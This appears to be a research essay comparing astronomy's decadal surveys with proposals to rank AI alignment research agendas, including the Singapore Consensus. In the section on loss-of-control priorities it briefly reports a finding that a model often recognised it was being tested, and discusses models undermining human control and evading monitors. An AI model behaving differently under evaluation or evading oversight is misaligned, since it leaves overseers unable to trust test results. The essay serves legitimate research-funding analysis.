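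By sticking with Webb, the first choice of one survey, NASA made the next survey's recommendations harder to carry out. The government could not easily have avoided this once it had spent several billion dollars on Webb, and the survey rules described earlier protect projects under construction. But as a result, a single project whose cost is underestimated can undo much of the ranking below it. The independent cost evaluations that began with the 2010 survey were partly meant to prevent this from happening again.

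### The Roman telescope

The 2010 survey's first choice among large space missions was WFIRST, a wide-field infrared telescope that NASA later renamed after Nancy Grace Roman, its first chief of astronomy. The survey's estimate was about $1.6 billion, with a launch in 2020. Burrows points out that nobody had originally intended it as a flagship, and in 2017 NASA was reviewing its cost for fear of another "JWST trap", in which one large mission leaves too little money for small ones. The cost eventually reached about $4.3 billion, after a redesign around a larger mirror.

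Roman was nearly cancelled for political as well as technical reasons. The administration's budget requests for fiscal 2019, 2020 and 2021 all proposed to end it, but Congress funded it each time. The telescope launched on 30 August 2026, ahead of NASA's deadline of May 2027 but six years later than the survey had planned and just outside Pan and Trimble's 15-year limit. Nicola Fox, NASA's head of science, nevertheless presented the mission as a model of speed in an October 2026 talk. Welch (2026), in *NASA’s Nicola Fox*, reports that technicians were still installing the solar panels in late March.

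Roman is better evidence than Webb that a high rank can help. OMB tried three times to cancel Roman, and the project's supporters in Congress could answer that astronomers had ranked it first. They could also point to the money already spent and the jobs involved, so the rank may have been only one of several reasons the project survived.

### The two giant ground telescopes

American astronomers have wanted a giant ground-based telescope with a segmented mirror since the survey for the 2000s, two decades before Astro2020 ranked the Giant Magellan Telescope and the Thirty Meter Telescope first. Pan and Trimble expected Europe to finish its own giant telescope in Chile before either of these.

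In February 2024 the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, recommended a $1.6 billion limit for the American program, too little for a full share in both the Giant Magellan Telescope and the Thirty Meter Telescope. NSF's budget request for fiscal 2026 supported only the Giant Magellan, and in June 2025 the agency moved it into the final design phase. That is the last stage before a decision on construction money, and it does not commit NSF to building the telescope. The Thirty Meter Telescope has been stalled since protests halted work on Maunakea in Hawaii, and it has no NSF construction money to bring its partners back together.

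NSF's choice of the Giant Magellan is consistent with Astro2020, although a supporter of the Thirty Meter Telescope could also have cited the survey. Its decision rules allowed for backing a single telescope, taking into account which would better complement Europe's. On sky coverage alone, that favored the Thirty Meter Telescope, because the Giant Magellan is in Chile, like Europe's telescope, and covers the same half of the sky. But the rules also required a settled site, which only the Giant Magellan had.

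NSF has had good reason to be careful. According to Burrows, its astronomy budget fell in real terms over a decade while it took on the running costs of three large new observatories, including ALMA. Every telescope it helps to build adds to those costs. There are also practical problems, such as a shortage of electric power at the South Pole, one of the planned sites for the CMB-S4 telescopes.

### Research grants

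Surveys also recommend money for people, and agencies have found this advice easier to neglect. The most detailed evidence comes from planetary science, which has its own decadal survey and NASA division. The division's research and analysis grants pay scientists, mostly at universities and nonprofit institutes, to do basic research and interpret spacecraft data. *An Investigative Report on the Funding of NASA Planetary Research and Analysis* (Sykes, 2026) reconstructed spending on these grants, partly through freedom of information requests. NASA held the total roughly flat from fiscal 2011 to fiscal 2025, while inflation cut its value by more than 30 percent. The National Academies and Congress repeatedly told NASA to increase the funding during this period.

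Later in September 2026, Sykes issued a follow-up with a worse figure for the final year. Cowing (2026) published it in *FY 2025 NASA Planetary Research And Analysis Funding Cut*, under a headline that put the fiscal 2025 cut at more than half. The current planetary survey recommends that these grants receive 10 percent of the planetary division's budget, according to the American Astronomical Society's *Support Funding for Planetary Science* (2026).

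The apparent size of the shortfall depends on what counts as research. Sykes told the current survey's committee in *Understanding Planetary R&A* (2021) that NASA had given reviewers three very different funding histories between May 2017 and 2018. NASA could do this because no earlier survey had defined the grants. It also reports a broader total that includes research funded through missions and work not open to all applicants. The current survey defines the grants as openly competed ones only, which supports Sykes's way of counting. He used to run an institute whose scientists compete for this money, so he is not neutral, but he published his spreadsheets for others to check.

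The way NASA budgets for the grants makes them easy to neglect. A mission usually has a name, a price and a launch date, so people notice if it disappears. The grants have no single line in the President's budget request. NASA spreads them over several headings, including lunar exploration, Mars exploration and two classes of mission, and sometimes moves them between headings. A member of Congress would have needed something like Sykes's investigation to find out whether the agency had followed the survey.

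Burrows reports similar trouble in astronomy, where rising running costs and a growing number of applications at NSF had pushed the success rate for individual grants to its lowest in memory. NSF had also never fully funded a program for mid-sized projects that the 2010 survey recommended. This part of the record matters more for alignment than the part about telescopes, because most alignment money goes to researchers and computing in fairly small amounts. A committee that wanted funders to follow its advice would have to define each category of spending well enough for outsiders to check the totals.

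### The budget disputes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the administration published an outline budget for fiscal 2026 that would have cut NASA's science funding by 47 percent. The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?* calls the proposed cut to NASA's total budget the largest in a single year in the agency's history. The society, which campaigns for space exploration, organised advocates against the proposal. Both appropriations committees rejected the cuts that summer, and in January 2026 Congress passed a bill with nearly full funding for NASA and NSF.

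The most conspicuous loss was Mars Sample Return, the top priority of the current planetary survey. Congress agreed to cancel the mission, which would have brought home rock samples that the Perseverance rover had already collected. Lawmakers who voted for the bill regretted the cancellation and cited the mission's rank in a statement reproduced in The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science 2025*. In 2023, an outside review had put the mission's cost at $8 billion to $11 billion, far more than the survey expected, which gave Congress a reason to cancel it despite its rank. A NASA official quoted in ISS Tracker's *NASA grappling with planetary science funding shortfall* acknowledged that rank and said the agency was waiting for budget guidance.

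Planetary science funding had fallen short of its survey's projections well before this dispute. Kiraly and Dreier (2024) found that over the first two years of the survey's decade, NASA spent more than $1 billion less than the committee had projected. They expected large shortfalls for another five years.

For fiscal 2027 the administration again proposed cutting science by 47 percent and set NASA's total budget at $18.8 billion instead of $24.4 billion, according to the space news site Copernical. During the negotiations the White House asked for another $2 billion for Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon. The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub* calculates that this would bring Artemis funding to nearly $11 billion for the year, and warns that the money would have to come from other NASA work unless Congress raised the agency's total. No science survey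 ranked Artemis, because it is mainly a human exploration program. The surveys rank projects within a science budget but have little influence on its size.

Appropriations do not guarantee what researchers receive either. Congress gave NSF nearly full funding for fiscal 2026, but the agency was on course to make about half its usual number of astronomy grants.

NASA has also changed how it selects missions. In October 2026, *Faster To Science* (Fox 2026) announced Competition Model 2.0, which should cut the time between a call for proposals and the second-stage selection from 35 months to about 19.5 for several classes of mission. These include the astrophysics probes that Astro2020 recommended. Teams will first submit a scientific case, a plan for carrying out the science and a basic mission design. Detailed engineering and cost work will come later, in a study at one of NASA's main science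 centres. Flagships will continue under existing rules.

The new system doesn't formally change the survey rankings, and NASA will still choose each probe by competition, as Astro2020 expected. But the change postpones detailed cost information, which survey committees have been trying to get earlier since 2008. Choosing mainly on scientific merit could produce more ambitious missions, but also more unexpected costs.

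Fox's letter relays an instruction from Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, to concentrate funding on the "highest-priority missions" in every science division. The effect of that instruction depends largely on who defines the phrase. In March 2026 Isaacman had announced the Ignition initiatives to carry out the President's space policy. *NASA's Ignition Sequence Has Begun* (Cartier, 2026) describes their aim as faster missions and a shift towards human exploration of the Moon and Mars. An administrator can take a survey into account, as the law requires, and still give more weight to the President's policy.

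### Whether the ranking caused the funding

The telescopes built after decadal surveys recommended them do not prove that the surveys influenced agencies, because a committee could achieve a good record by ranking projects that agencies already intended to build. Supporters of the surveys often treat the telescopes as proof. Burrows, for instance, writes that the surveys led to Hubble, Spitzer, Chandra and the Very Large Array.

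Some recommended projects might have gone ahead without a survey's endorsement. Survey committees deliberately favor projects that are technically ready and affordable, which are the most likely to go ahead anyway. They also repeat earlier choices. The 1990s survey strongly supported the X-ray telescope that became Chandra, which the previous survey had already recommended, and the observatory that topped the 2010 survey's list of ground-based projects had appeared in the one before it. NASA itself commissioned the four flagship concepts that Astro2020 considered.

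Bahcall's account of his survey shows that government officials and the survey committee influenced each other. Before the committee began work, he asked agency heads, congressional staff and OMB what the report should address. NASA's administrator requested a chapter on astronomy from the Moon, and NSF's director suggested one on high-speed computing. Bahcall did not ask officials which projects they favored, and his committee evaluated proposals in confidence. Still, its highest priority for space, a better balance between large and small missions, matched the views of Daniel Goldin. Goldin made that balance a theme of NASA's program when he later became administrator, though he might well have done so without the survey.

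Bahcall's committee made more support for researchers and existing equipment its top priority for ground-based astronomy. He judged the recommendation very successful at NASA and only modestly so at NSF, but admitted that nobody could know how bad things would have been without it. The same doubt applies to Sykes's figures, since planetary grants might have fallen further if no survey had asked for an increase. Pan and Trimble similarly note that there is no "placebo control" to show what astronomy would have achieved with different telescopes from the ones that were built.

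The most useful evidence comes from cases in which funders disagreed with the survey's priorities. Hubble is a good example, and it complicates Burrows's claim. The survey for the 1970s left the telescope out of its top four priorities, and in 1974 a House subcommittee cited this when it removed the planning money. Astronomers, including Bahcall, lobbied to reverse the decision, and members of the old survey committee signed a statement giving the telescope first place among new space instruments. Congress restored part of the money. The low rank evidently hurt the project, and the astronomers thought the damage worth repairing before they went back to Congress. Joel Parriott's experience at OMB, where he used low ranks to turn away lobbyists, also suggests that a low rank can hurt a project. Rankings may be better at stopping projects than at securing money for them.

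The recent disputes are weak evidence that the surveys influence funding. Congress rejected cuts to nearly all of NASA science in January 2026, so the projects that survived included many with no particular rank, and the leading planetary mission was not among them. Roman's rescues are stronger evidence because the administration had singled it out. The research grants are evidence against the surveys' influence, because the surveys recommended something that NASA was apparently reluctant to provide, and funding stayed flat even though Congress agreed with the surveys.

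A proper test would compare projects on either side of a survey's cut-off. Researchers could match ranked projects with some of the many rejected ones by cost, technical readiness and earlier agency spending, then see which received money. If well-prepared projects just below the line went ahead almost as often as those just above it, the ranking would have made little difference. COBE, the first satellite to study the oldest light in the universe, succeeded even though, according to Pan and Trimble, no survey ever quite prioritised it. One example can't show how often unranked projects succeed, and even a full comparison would involve only a few dozen large projects over 60 years.

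Comparing projects by rank within a single list is simpler but less informative. Of Bahcall's ten medium-sized projects, agencies had begun the top three by 1997, made some progress on the next four, and dropped two of the last three. One would expect this pattern if rank mattered, but also if the committee had put the easiest projects first.

Agencies' plans from before each survey would be the best evidence of whether it changed their priorities. If NASA had a written order of preference and changed it after the report, the survey would be the likely cause. Astro2020 offers a partial test, because the committee asked for a telescope of about 6 metres that none of NASA's four teams had proposed. NASA has since begun preparatory work on such a telescope, the Habitable Worlds Observatory. The agency already wanted a flagship, but the survey seems to have determined which one.

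Measuring the influence of an alignment ranking would be even harder. Funders already support interpretability, so if a committee ranked it first and they kept funding it, the ranking would look successful even if it hadn't changed how they spent their money. Funders could make the effect measurable by recording how they planned to divide their money before they saw the committee's list.

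## The case for a ranked survey of alignment agendas

A committee's list can improve on funders' own plans only if funders are getting something wrong, and O'Brien and colleagues think they may well be. They see three obstacles to research on AI reliability and security: too little money, too few people with the right skills, and uncertainty about which directions reduce the most risk per dollar. A ranking addresses the third obstacle and would make better use of the available money and people.

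They looked at the main overviews of the field, including the 2025 Singapore document, and found that none tried to rank research directions. Without a ranking, they argue, funders, officials and new researchers risk favouring the most visible laboratories and already fashionable methods over less publicised work that might achieve more. They cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who described in 1968 how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Funders' own lists don't correct for this. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns applicants that the amount of detail in an entry on its alignment agenda isn't a sign of importance and mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators have worked on so far.

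The value of a ranking depends on how much agendas differ in usefulness. Suppose a funder divides $100 million equally among ten agendas, and one reduces risk ten times as much per dollar as each of the others. If every million spent on the other nine buys one unit of risk reduction, the total is 190 units. Moving $10 million from those nine to the best one raises the total to 280. If all ten were equally useful, moving the money would not change the total. The case for ranking therefore depends on agendas differing greatly and on experts being able to tell which are better.

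### Neglected work and missing pieces

Rethink Priorities is more concerned with work that nobody is doing, so it wants repeated scans of the field. According to an estimate in its summary of Dickens's study, advocacy and communication, the gap mentioned earlier, receive less than a tenth of the funding that research does.

The study shows how hard it is for one person to scan a field. Dickens had three months and narrowed his review to two subjects: advocacy about the risk of human extinction, and the effects of advanced AI on animals. He left out technical research partly because others knew more about it, and wrote that he was not well placed to say which technical subfields lacked money. A panel of specialists would be better placed to judge that. But he also thought many grantmakers, including UK AISI, were already looking for neglected technical ideas. If so, a survey of alignment agendas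 would find fewer gaps than his study found in advocacy.

Even diligent funders can overlook the same gap, or fill the same one twice, if they don't know what the others support. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), which draws on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries, found "no shared map" of funding where AI safety meets cybersecurity. The forum considers the way money reaches researchers a bigger problem than the amount, and plans a joint roadmap to guide public and philanthropic funders.

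Some people in AI safety go further and want one public plan for the whole field. They argue that AI could still be dangerous even if every project met its own goals. For example, if researchers found a dependable way to stop a misaligned system from doing harm, someone would still have to get every developer to use it. The plan would be a short list of steps that together ought to be enough to make AI safe, revised whenever someone proposed a better step. They think even a flawed plan would help, because its weak points would show where people and money should go.

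Ranking agendas can conflict with funding a complete set of them. If safety requires both a control method and a way to enforce its use, a funder who backs only the higher-ranked one may end up with nothing useful. Astronomers have a milder version of this problem. The National Academies justify the range of projects in Astro2020 by saying that connected scientific questions need a connected program. An alignment committee would have to identify work that is useful only in combination and rank it as a package.

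### What a ranking would add to the existing lists

Overviews of a research field rarely recommend stopping anything, but Astro2020 advised NASA to stop operating SOFIA, an infrared telescope in a converted airliner, by 2023. NASA already planned to, which made the recommendation easier to make, but it still showed astronomers that their own colleagues agreed. A committee could say more credibly than researchers or funders that an alignment agenda is no longer worth pursuing. Researchers who have built careers on the agenda are unlikely to say so, and a funder outside the field may hesitate to overrule them.

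A ranking would also give officials something to cite. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a government could adopt the gaps they found as official priorities, which might attract money from companies and charities even if the government spent none itself. Several of them work at IAPS, whose *Response to OSTP RFI*, a submission to the White House science office, mentions their survey as one of the institute's qualifications for recommending four goals for federal AI research. Using a ranking to advise officials is easier than getting them to follow it.

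The closest proposal to an alignment survey is in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025). Kraprayoon, who helped write the expert survey, wants the White House science office and NSF to publish an annual review of progress that identifies the most important challenges, so that agencies, Congress and companies share a set of priorities. The proposal covers the reliability and security of AI systems, which includes testing them for deception but leaves out much of alignment. Two government offices would choose the priorities, whereas astronomers rely on an independent committee.

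Finally, researchers who wanted a high rank would have to say what their work would cost and what it should achieve by when. Grant applicants already do this for single projects, but nobody requires it for whole agendas. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) does some of this for the neighbouring field of AI security. After a group of experts had ranked the possible projects, specialists wrote two or three pages on each of 18 priority areas in a standard format. Each entry defines a problem, explains its importance, suggests projects and describes what success would require, but the format did not require a cost estimate or a deadline.

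### An alignment survey modelled on Astro2020

The following arrangement applies the Astro2020 procedure to alignment. Several of its parts already exist in AI, but nobody has proposed the arrangement as a whole.

The convener would need enough standing to recruit respected people, and no stake in any agenda. The National Academies are an obvious candidate. D'Amico reports that their April 2026 meeting on AI security, which NSF requested, will lead to an issue paper on research priorities and gaps. NSF's *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* lists a $250,000 award for the meeting and paper. A committee that compared alignment agendas for two years would presumably cost much more. Singapore is another possibility, and might suit funders outside the United States better. Its May 2026 meeting drew more than a hundred researchers from 13 countries, according to the Paris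 Peace Forum.

The sponsors would be funders willing to use the result, perhaps including NSF, UK AISI and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Before the committee met, the sponsors would agree on its task and tell it roughly how much they expected to spend.

Two sets of panels would follow. The first would decide which AI failures are most important for alignment research to prevent, without discussing funding. They would need to start with what "alignment" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that researchers pursue under that name: getting systems to do tasks reliably, avoiding harm to society, and preventing AI from taking over. Work towards one can set back another. For example, a researcher who wants reliable systems will welcome a method that stops a model from making things up, but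 one who fears a takeover may object that it also makes a model with hidden aims more competent. The second set of panels would then judge which agendas could deal with the failures the first set had chosen.

Researchers would submit each agenda on a common template, stating which failure it addresses, what its supporters assume about future AI systems, how much staff and computing it needs, and what result would persuade them to give it up. An interpretability team, for instance, might commit to finding harmful aims that another team had deliberately trained into a model. It would have to say how many it expected to find within two years, in how large a model, and with how many false alarms. The panels could start with the descriptions O'Brien and colleagues have published of the research areas in their survey, and with the spreadsheet of agendas and papers that accompanies Arb Research's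 *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

People with no stake in an agenda would check its costs and prospects. Gekker and colleagues did a simple version of this. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated each project's importance, and seven others separately estimated the effort it would take. Researchers then counted existing work on the same problem, and calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

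If two projects are equally important and equally hard, but no groups are working on the first and nine are working on the second, the second scores a tenth as much. For alignment, this would rank crowded agendas lower, which makes sense for a funder deciding where the next grant should go. But the count of groups treats small and large groups the same, and it covers only public work, so it could miss much of the research inside AI companies.

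The choice of scale also affects the ranking. Gekker and colleagues converted importance ratings of 1 to 5 into –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the experts. If ten experts all rate a project 4, it averages 10. If three of them rate it 5 instead, the average rises to 37, enough for a place in the published top ten for importance. This scale suits a field in which a few projects matter far more than the rest, but it lets three enthusiasts on a small panel determine the result.

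The formula also produced very different lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. The experts rated a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems as the most important project, with an average score of 46.89, but its cost-effectiveness was only 0.18. An online collection of security tools and training materials scored 8.75 for importance but ranked first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, because it would be easy to make. An alignment committee would have to tell funders which kind of list to follow. It could also test an agenda's prospects more directly than through ratings by paying an independent team to reproduce the agenda's main result before ranking it.

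The ranking also involved people with something to gain. Gekker and several co-authors work at Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and Irregular staff helped design the ranking method. Specifications for top-level security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The team disclosed the conflict, and RAND, the research organisation that jointly led the work, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them whether the method could have favoured Irregular. An alignment survey might have to accept this safeguard, although it is weaker than keeping advocates off the committee.

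Budget scenarios would show how the list changes with the money available. O'Brien and colleagues make separate recommendations for sums below $10 million over two years and for larger programs lasting two to five years. Kraprayoon estimates that a fellowship for young researchers would cost about $40 million a year, or $5 million to $10 million for a pilot. An alignment committee could make recommendations for its whole program at half the present budget, at the present budget and at double. A shared computing cluster for outside researchers might rank first if the budget doubled but be dropped if it were halved.

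Existing proposals offer least on decision rules, which set out in advance what funders should do when circumstances change. Gekker and colleagues describe their agenda as a living draft, and O'Brien and colleagues would like to keep their survey continuously up to date, but neither team provides such rules. One rule might require funders to stop expanding an agenda that had missed two milestones in a row, or to move their money elsewhere once AI companies were paying for the same work. Another might require a new review if developers adopted a new kind of model on which an agenda's methods had never worked.

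### What would happen to low-ranked agendas

The ranking could do harm if funders took it as permission to drop everything near the bottom. Telescopes that rank low are usually delayed, and they can still observe the same stars later. But if an alignment agenda loses its funding, its researchers may leave for AI companies, and nobody may resume the work before the systems it was meant for are built. If the committee misjudged that agenda, every funder that trusted the ranking would make the same mistake at once.

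A ranking doesn't require giving all the money to the top agenda, however. Suppose the top agenda has a 30 percent chance of solving some problem at its current funding, and doubling that funding would raise the chance to only 33 percent. If the same extra money would give a lower-ranked agenda a 10 percent chance, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 – (0.7 × 0.9), or 37 percent. The extra money should therefore go to the second agenda, even though it is only a third as likely to succeed. The advantage shrinks if both agendas rest on the same assumption, which is a good reason for the template to ask about assumptions.

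Astronomers protect small and exploratory work by setting money aside for it. The National Academies' Astro2020 survey treated small and medium-sized projects, which agencies choose by open competition, as essential to a balanced program. Its first priority for basic research support was to increase NSF's grants to individual astronomers, with the increase reaching $16.5 million a year by 2028. It also recommended that NSF more than triple its $6 million program for new instruments and technology over the same period.

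An alignment committee could likewise recommend that each funder reserve a fixed share, perhaps a fifth, for work that the ranking placed low or missed. The share should probably be larger than in astronomy, because alignment researchers know less about which methods will work. To avoid what happened to NASA's planetary research grants, funders would need to state the percentage and publish accounts for it. Astro2020 asked agencies to report how many proposals they received and what proportion succeeded, and alignment funders could do the same for the reserved share.

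Setting money aside would do less for agendas that are both unpopular and expensive. A mathematician working on agent foundations can make progress on a small grant, but a team that has to train large models to test its idea needs more, so a low rank could still end its work.

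## The case for agreed priorities without a ranking

If researchers agree on a list of priorities without ranking them, no agenda can lose its funding for coming last. AI safety already has such a list, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which includes most of alignment. The first edition came out on 8 May 2025, twelve days after the meeting that discussed it, and a second followed in July 2026. People from rival companies and rival governments contributed to both editions. The list doesn't rank the priorities or estimate their costs. Its supporters have good reasons for omitting this information, even though a funder could reasonably want it.

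### How Singapore produced the two editions

Singapore's government held the first meeting on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark of MIT and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had prepared a draft for them to criticise. According to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the committee drew mainly on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments. The committee also used existing research agendas, including those of UK AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the text was revised several times.

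The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. People from two funders, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also took part. All of them contributed as individuals, so they did not commit their employers to anything.

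A second edition was still uncertain in January 2026, when the digital minister said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (Teo, 2026) that the government was "assessing the need" for another meeting. The meeting took place on 18 and 19 May, with a 14-member steering committee that included all eight planners from 2025. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev were the lead writers. There were again more than 100 contributors, now including staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which had anyone on the 2025 list.

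### What the 2026 edition covers

The 2026 edition has four main headings. Risk assessment is research on how likely and severe a harm would be. Development covers ways to specify what an AI system should do, build it accordingly, and verify the result. Control means monitoring a system once it is running and stepping in when it misbehaves. Societal resilience covers ways to prepare the rest of society for when the first three fail.

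In 2025, resilience had a single paragraph at the end of the chapter on control. It later got its own chapter because incidents of misuse and malfunction had multiplied, and prevention was evidently not stopping them. Another reason was concern about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The best of these were estimated to be only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, and users can strip out most of their safeguards.

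A companion report covers AI agents, because businesses were adopting them quickly while doubting their reliability. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. A note for policymakers sorts the research into seven policy areas and lists the directions in each that "experts judge most urgent".

The area closest to alignment is loss of control, which includes the problem of overseeing AI systems that do AI research. It has six priorities:

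- tests that still work on a model that can tell a test from real use
- measurements of how able and how inclined models are to undermine human control, with clear limits on what is acceptable
- ways to check that AI systems supervising other AI systems are trustworthy
- ways to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable
- AI systems that cannot pursue goals of their own, as guards on systems that can
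- measurements of how far AI has automated AI research, and secure ways for outside authorities to know how developers use their models internally

The paper gives evidence that the first problem is already serious. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence that the model was aligned. But the paper does not say whether this problem should come before the other five, or what progress on any of them would cost. The six problems also need very different things from a funder. A university group could study written reasoning on an ordinary grant, but nobody outside a company can measure its internal use of AI without the company's cooperation.

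### Why the contributors might prefer a list

One advantage of agreeing on priorities without ranking them is speed. The Singapore writers published about two months after their second meeting and could start from the previous text, while Astro2020 took nearly three years. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) call the list "a living document" that will change with the technology. Two editions are limited evidence, but a committee could plausibly repeat this process every year, which no decadal survey could do.

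A list is also easier to agree on than a ranking. The conclusion of the 2026 paper reports a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities", but adds that not everyone agrees on how to prioritise them. The contributors largely agreed on what belongs on the list, but not all of them agreed on the order.

People can agree that loss of control is a research priority without agreeing on where it ranks. The 2025 edition quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts think loss of control within the next several years is implausible and others think it likely. Someone who considers it improbable can still support research on it as a precaution. To rank it against AI-assisted cyberattacks, the contributors would first have had to settle how probable it is, which they were not going to do in a two-day meeting.

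Rival developers also have reason to prefer an unranked list. Competitors lose little by cooperating in some areas, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. In AI, one such area is filtering instructions for biological weapons out of training data. No developer gains an advantage by keeping those instructions, so a Chinese laboratory and an American one can both endorse the work. A company's scientists, even acting as individuals, would find it harder to endorse a ranking that put their employer's main safety program near the bottom.

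The most interesting argument for an unranked list comes from layered defences, the idea around which both editions are organised. Suppose an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that runs the model itself can monitor users and block dangerous requests, but it loses that control once anyone can download the model. It can still remove dangerous material from the data before training. The 2026 edition cites an experiment in which this made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied later in training did. If that fails, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. A funder who backed only the best of these defences would leave people exposed whenever it failed.

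Suppose three layers of defence each stop half of all attempts to cause harm, and they fail independently. One attempt in eight gets through. If researchers improve any one layer so that it stops three-quarters of attempts, only one in sixteen gets through. In that sense no layer is more important than another, which is a good reason to list them all.

But improving one layer could cost far more than improving another. If the same improvement costs $5 million in one layer and $50 million in another, a funder should start with the first and move on when further progress there becomes expensive. So the need for layered defences justifies spreading money across layers over time, but it doesn't determine which layer should get the next grant. The layers may also not fail independently. A model that can recognise a test may also be good at evading the monitors that watch it in use, in which case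 testing and monitoring would fail together.

### What a funder could learn from it

The list would be a useful introduction for a foundation that has $10 million for alignment research and no specialists on its staff. It defines the main terms, describes what each kind of research is for, and leaves out work that would only make AI more powerful. It also warns about "safetywashing", which means justifying research on safety grounds when it does not improve safety on balance. It applies this warning to scalable oversight, since methods for supervising very capable systems could also help developers build systems that people can't monitor.

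A reader could begin to build a ranking from these comments. The 2026 document says it is unclear whether interpretability offers practical advantages over simpler methods. It describes research on the wider effects of AI on society as "greatly under-emphasized". On AI-made images of sexual abuse, it describes the science as fairly mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. The foundation might reasonably conclude that another research grant on that subject would achieve less than a campaign for common standards. But it would have to collect such remarks from across the document and weigh them itself.

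The expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues is much more helpful on what a given sum can buy. The experts rated tractability by what an extra $10 million over two years would achieve, and they judged eight areas highly important but beyond the reach of that sum. One was research on extracting information that models have learned but do not output. A foundation with $10 million could use these ratings to rule out a project it couldn't afford alone, or to look for partners.

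Experienced funders would learn less from the Singapore list. UK AISI's research agenda was one of the sources for the 2025 draft, so the list partly reflects the agency's own views.

An unranked list can also drop topics without explanation. The 2025 edition had an entry on agent foundations and corrigibility, which is research on making AI systems accept correction or shutdown. The main 2026 report has no such entry, although the companion report covers the interruption of agents. The summary of key updates doesn't mention the change. The writers may have needed the space, or contributors may have lost confidence in the research, but funders and researchers in the field can't tell which. By contrast, the Astro2020 committee explicitly recommended that NASA stop operating a telescope.

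### Whether any funder has used it

The organisers hoped that funders would use *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which was meant to identify areas "broadly agreed to be valuable, and prioritised". IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange* says that countries must cooperate to "optimise limited resources". The 2026 text is also intended to inform research funding.

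There is little sign that the Singapore list has influenced funding so far. Singapore's own government would be the obvious first user, and in January 2026 it announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research between 2025 and 2030. In the speech announcing the money, Teo mentioned the list as an achievement of the previous year's conference but did not present it as a guide to the spending. Her ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), includes responsible AI, resource-efficient AI and general-purpose AI among its priorities for fundamental research. These categories are far broader than anything on the Singapore list, and the announcement does not connect them to it.

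Schmidt Sciences, which had someone at the 2025 meeting, describes its call for proposals on trustworthy AI as "grounded in our research agenda". It has also joined ARIA, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation in calling for research on how AI agents from different owners affect one another. The 2026 edition has a section on the same subject, and Teo had predicted in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that the subject would come up. But the funders could easily have chosen this subject without the list. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* cites earlier research papers to justify the call, and the Singapore writers cite work by some of the same researchers. The most likely explanation for the overlap is that everyone had noticed the same problem.

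The 2026 edition has been out for only five months, so it is too early to judge, and funders may have consulted either edition without saying so. Still, a funder that wanted to show it had followed a decadal survey could point to the top-ranked project. Almost any grant for AI safety research would comply with the Singapore list, so it is hard to say what following it would look like.

Supporters of the list could reply that it was meant to leave the decision to funders, who have different aims and can each apply their own weights. A foundation that cares most about pandemics can start with the section on biological security, and one that fears an AI takeover can start with loss of control. This is a fair defence, and the note on policy areas makes it easier for funders to use the list this way. Anyone writing a single ranking would have to choose between those two foundations' aims, or average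 them into something that suited neither.

But weights are of little use without estimates to apply them to. The foundation that fears a takeover still has six priorities to choose from. To choose well, it needs to know what each would cost, who already funds it and how likely it is to work, and the list leaves out all three. The writers could add the first two without producing a ranking. Rough costs and current funding are matters of fact, or nearly so, and a contributor could accept a figure for a rival's research without conceding that the research was better than their own. Adding them would slow the work somewhat, but it would probably help funders more than another round of comments on the text.

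### What "consensus" means here

The Singapore writers and the National Academies both use the word "consensus", but they require different things of participants. A decadal survey committee has to agree on its whole text, including the ranking, and then respond to outside referees. In Singapore, a small group drafted the text and a much larger one commented on it. The 2026 writers don't report a vote or a review by outside referees. The listed contributors took part, but they may not all endorse every priority.

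Conflicts of interest matter less for an unranked list than for a ranking. The Academies try to keep advocates off their committees because a biased member could push a rival's telescope down the order. The Singapore committees include people whose own ideas are on the list. The fifth priority under loss of control, a proposal to use AI systems without goals as guards, draws on Bengio's work on "Scientist AI". In the 2025 edition, an example of promising research on loss of control came from an MIT group that included Tegmark. Excluding Bengio and Tegmark would have deprived the list of two of its best-known supporters, and including their ideas didn't push anyone else's down. If the same committee were asked to rank its priorities, it would need new rules on conflicts of interest, and possibly new members.

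## The case for leaving the choice to separate funders

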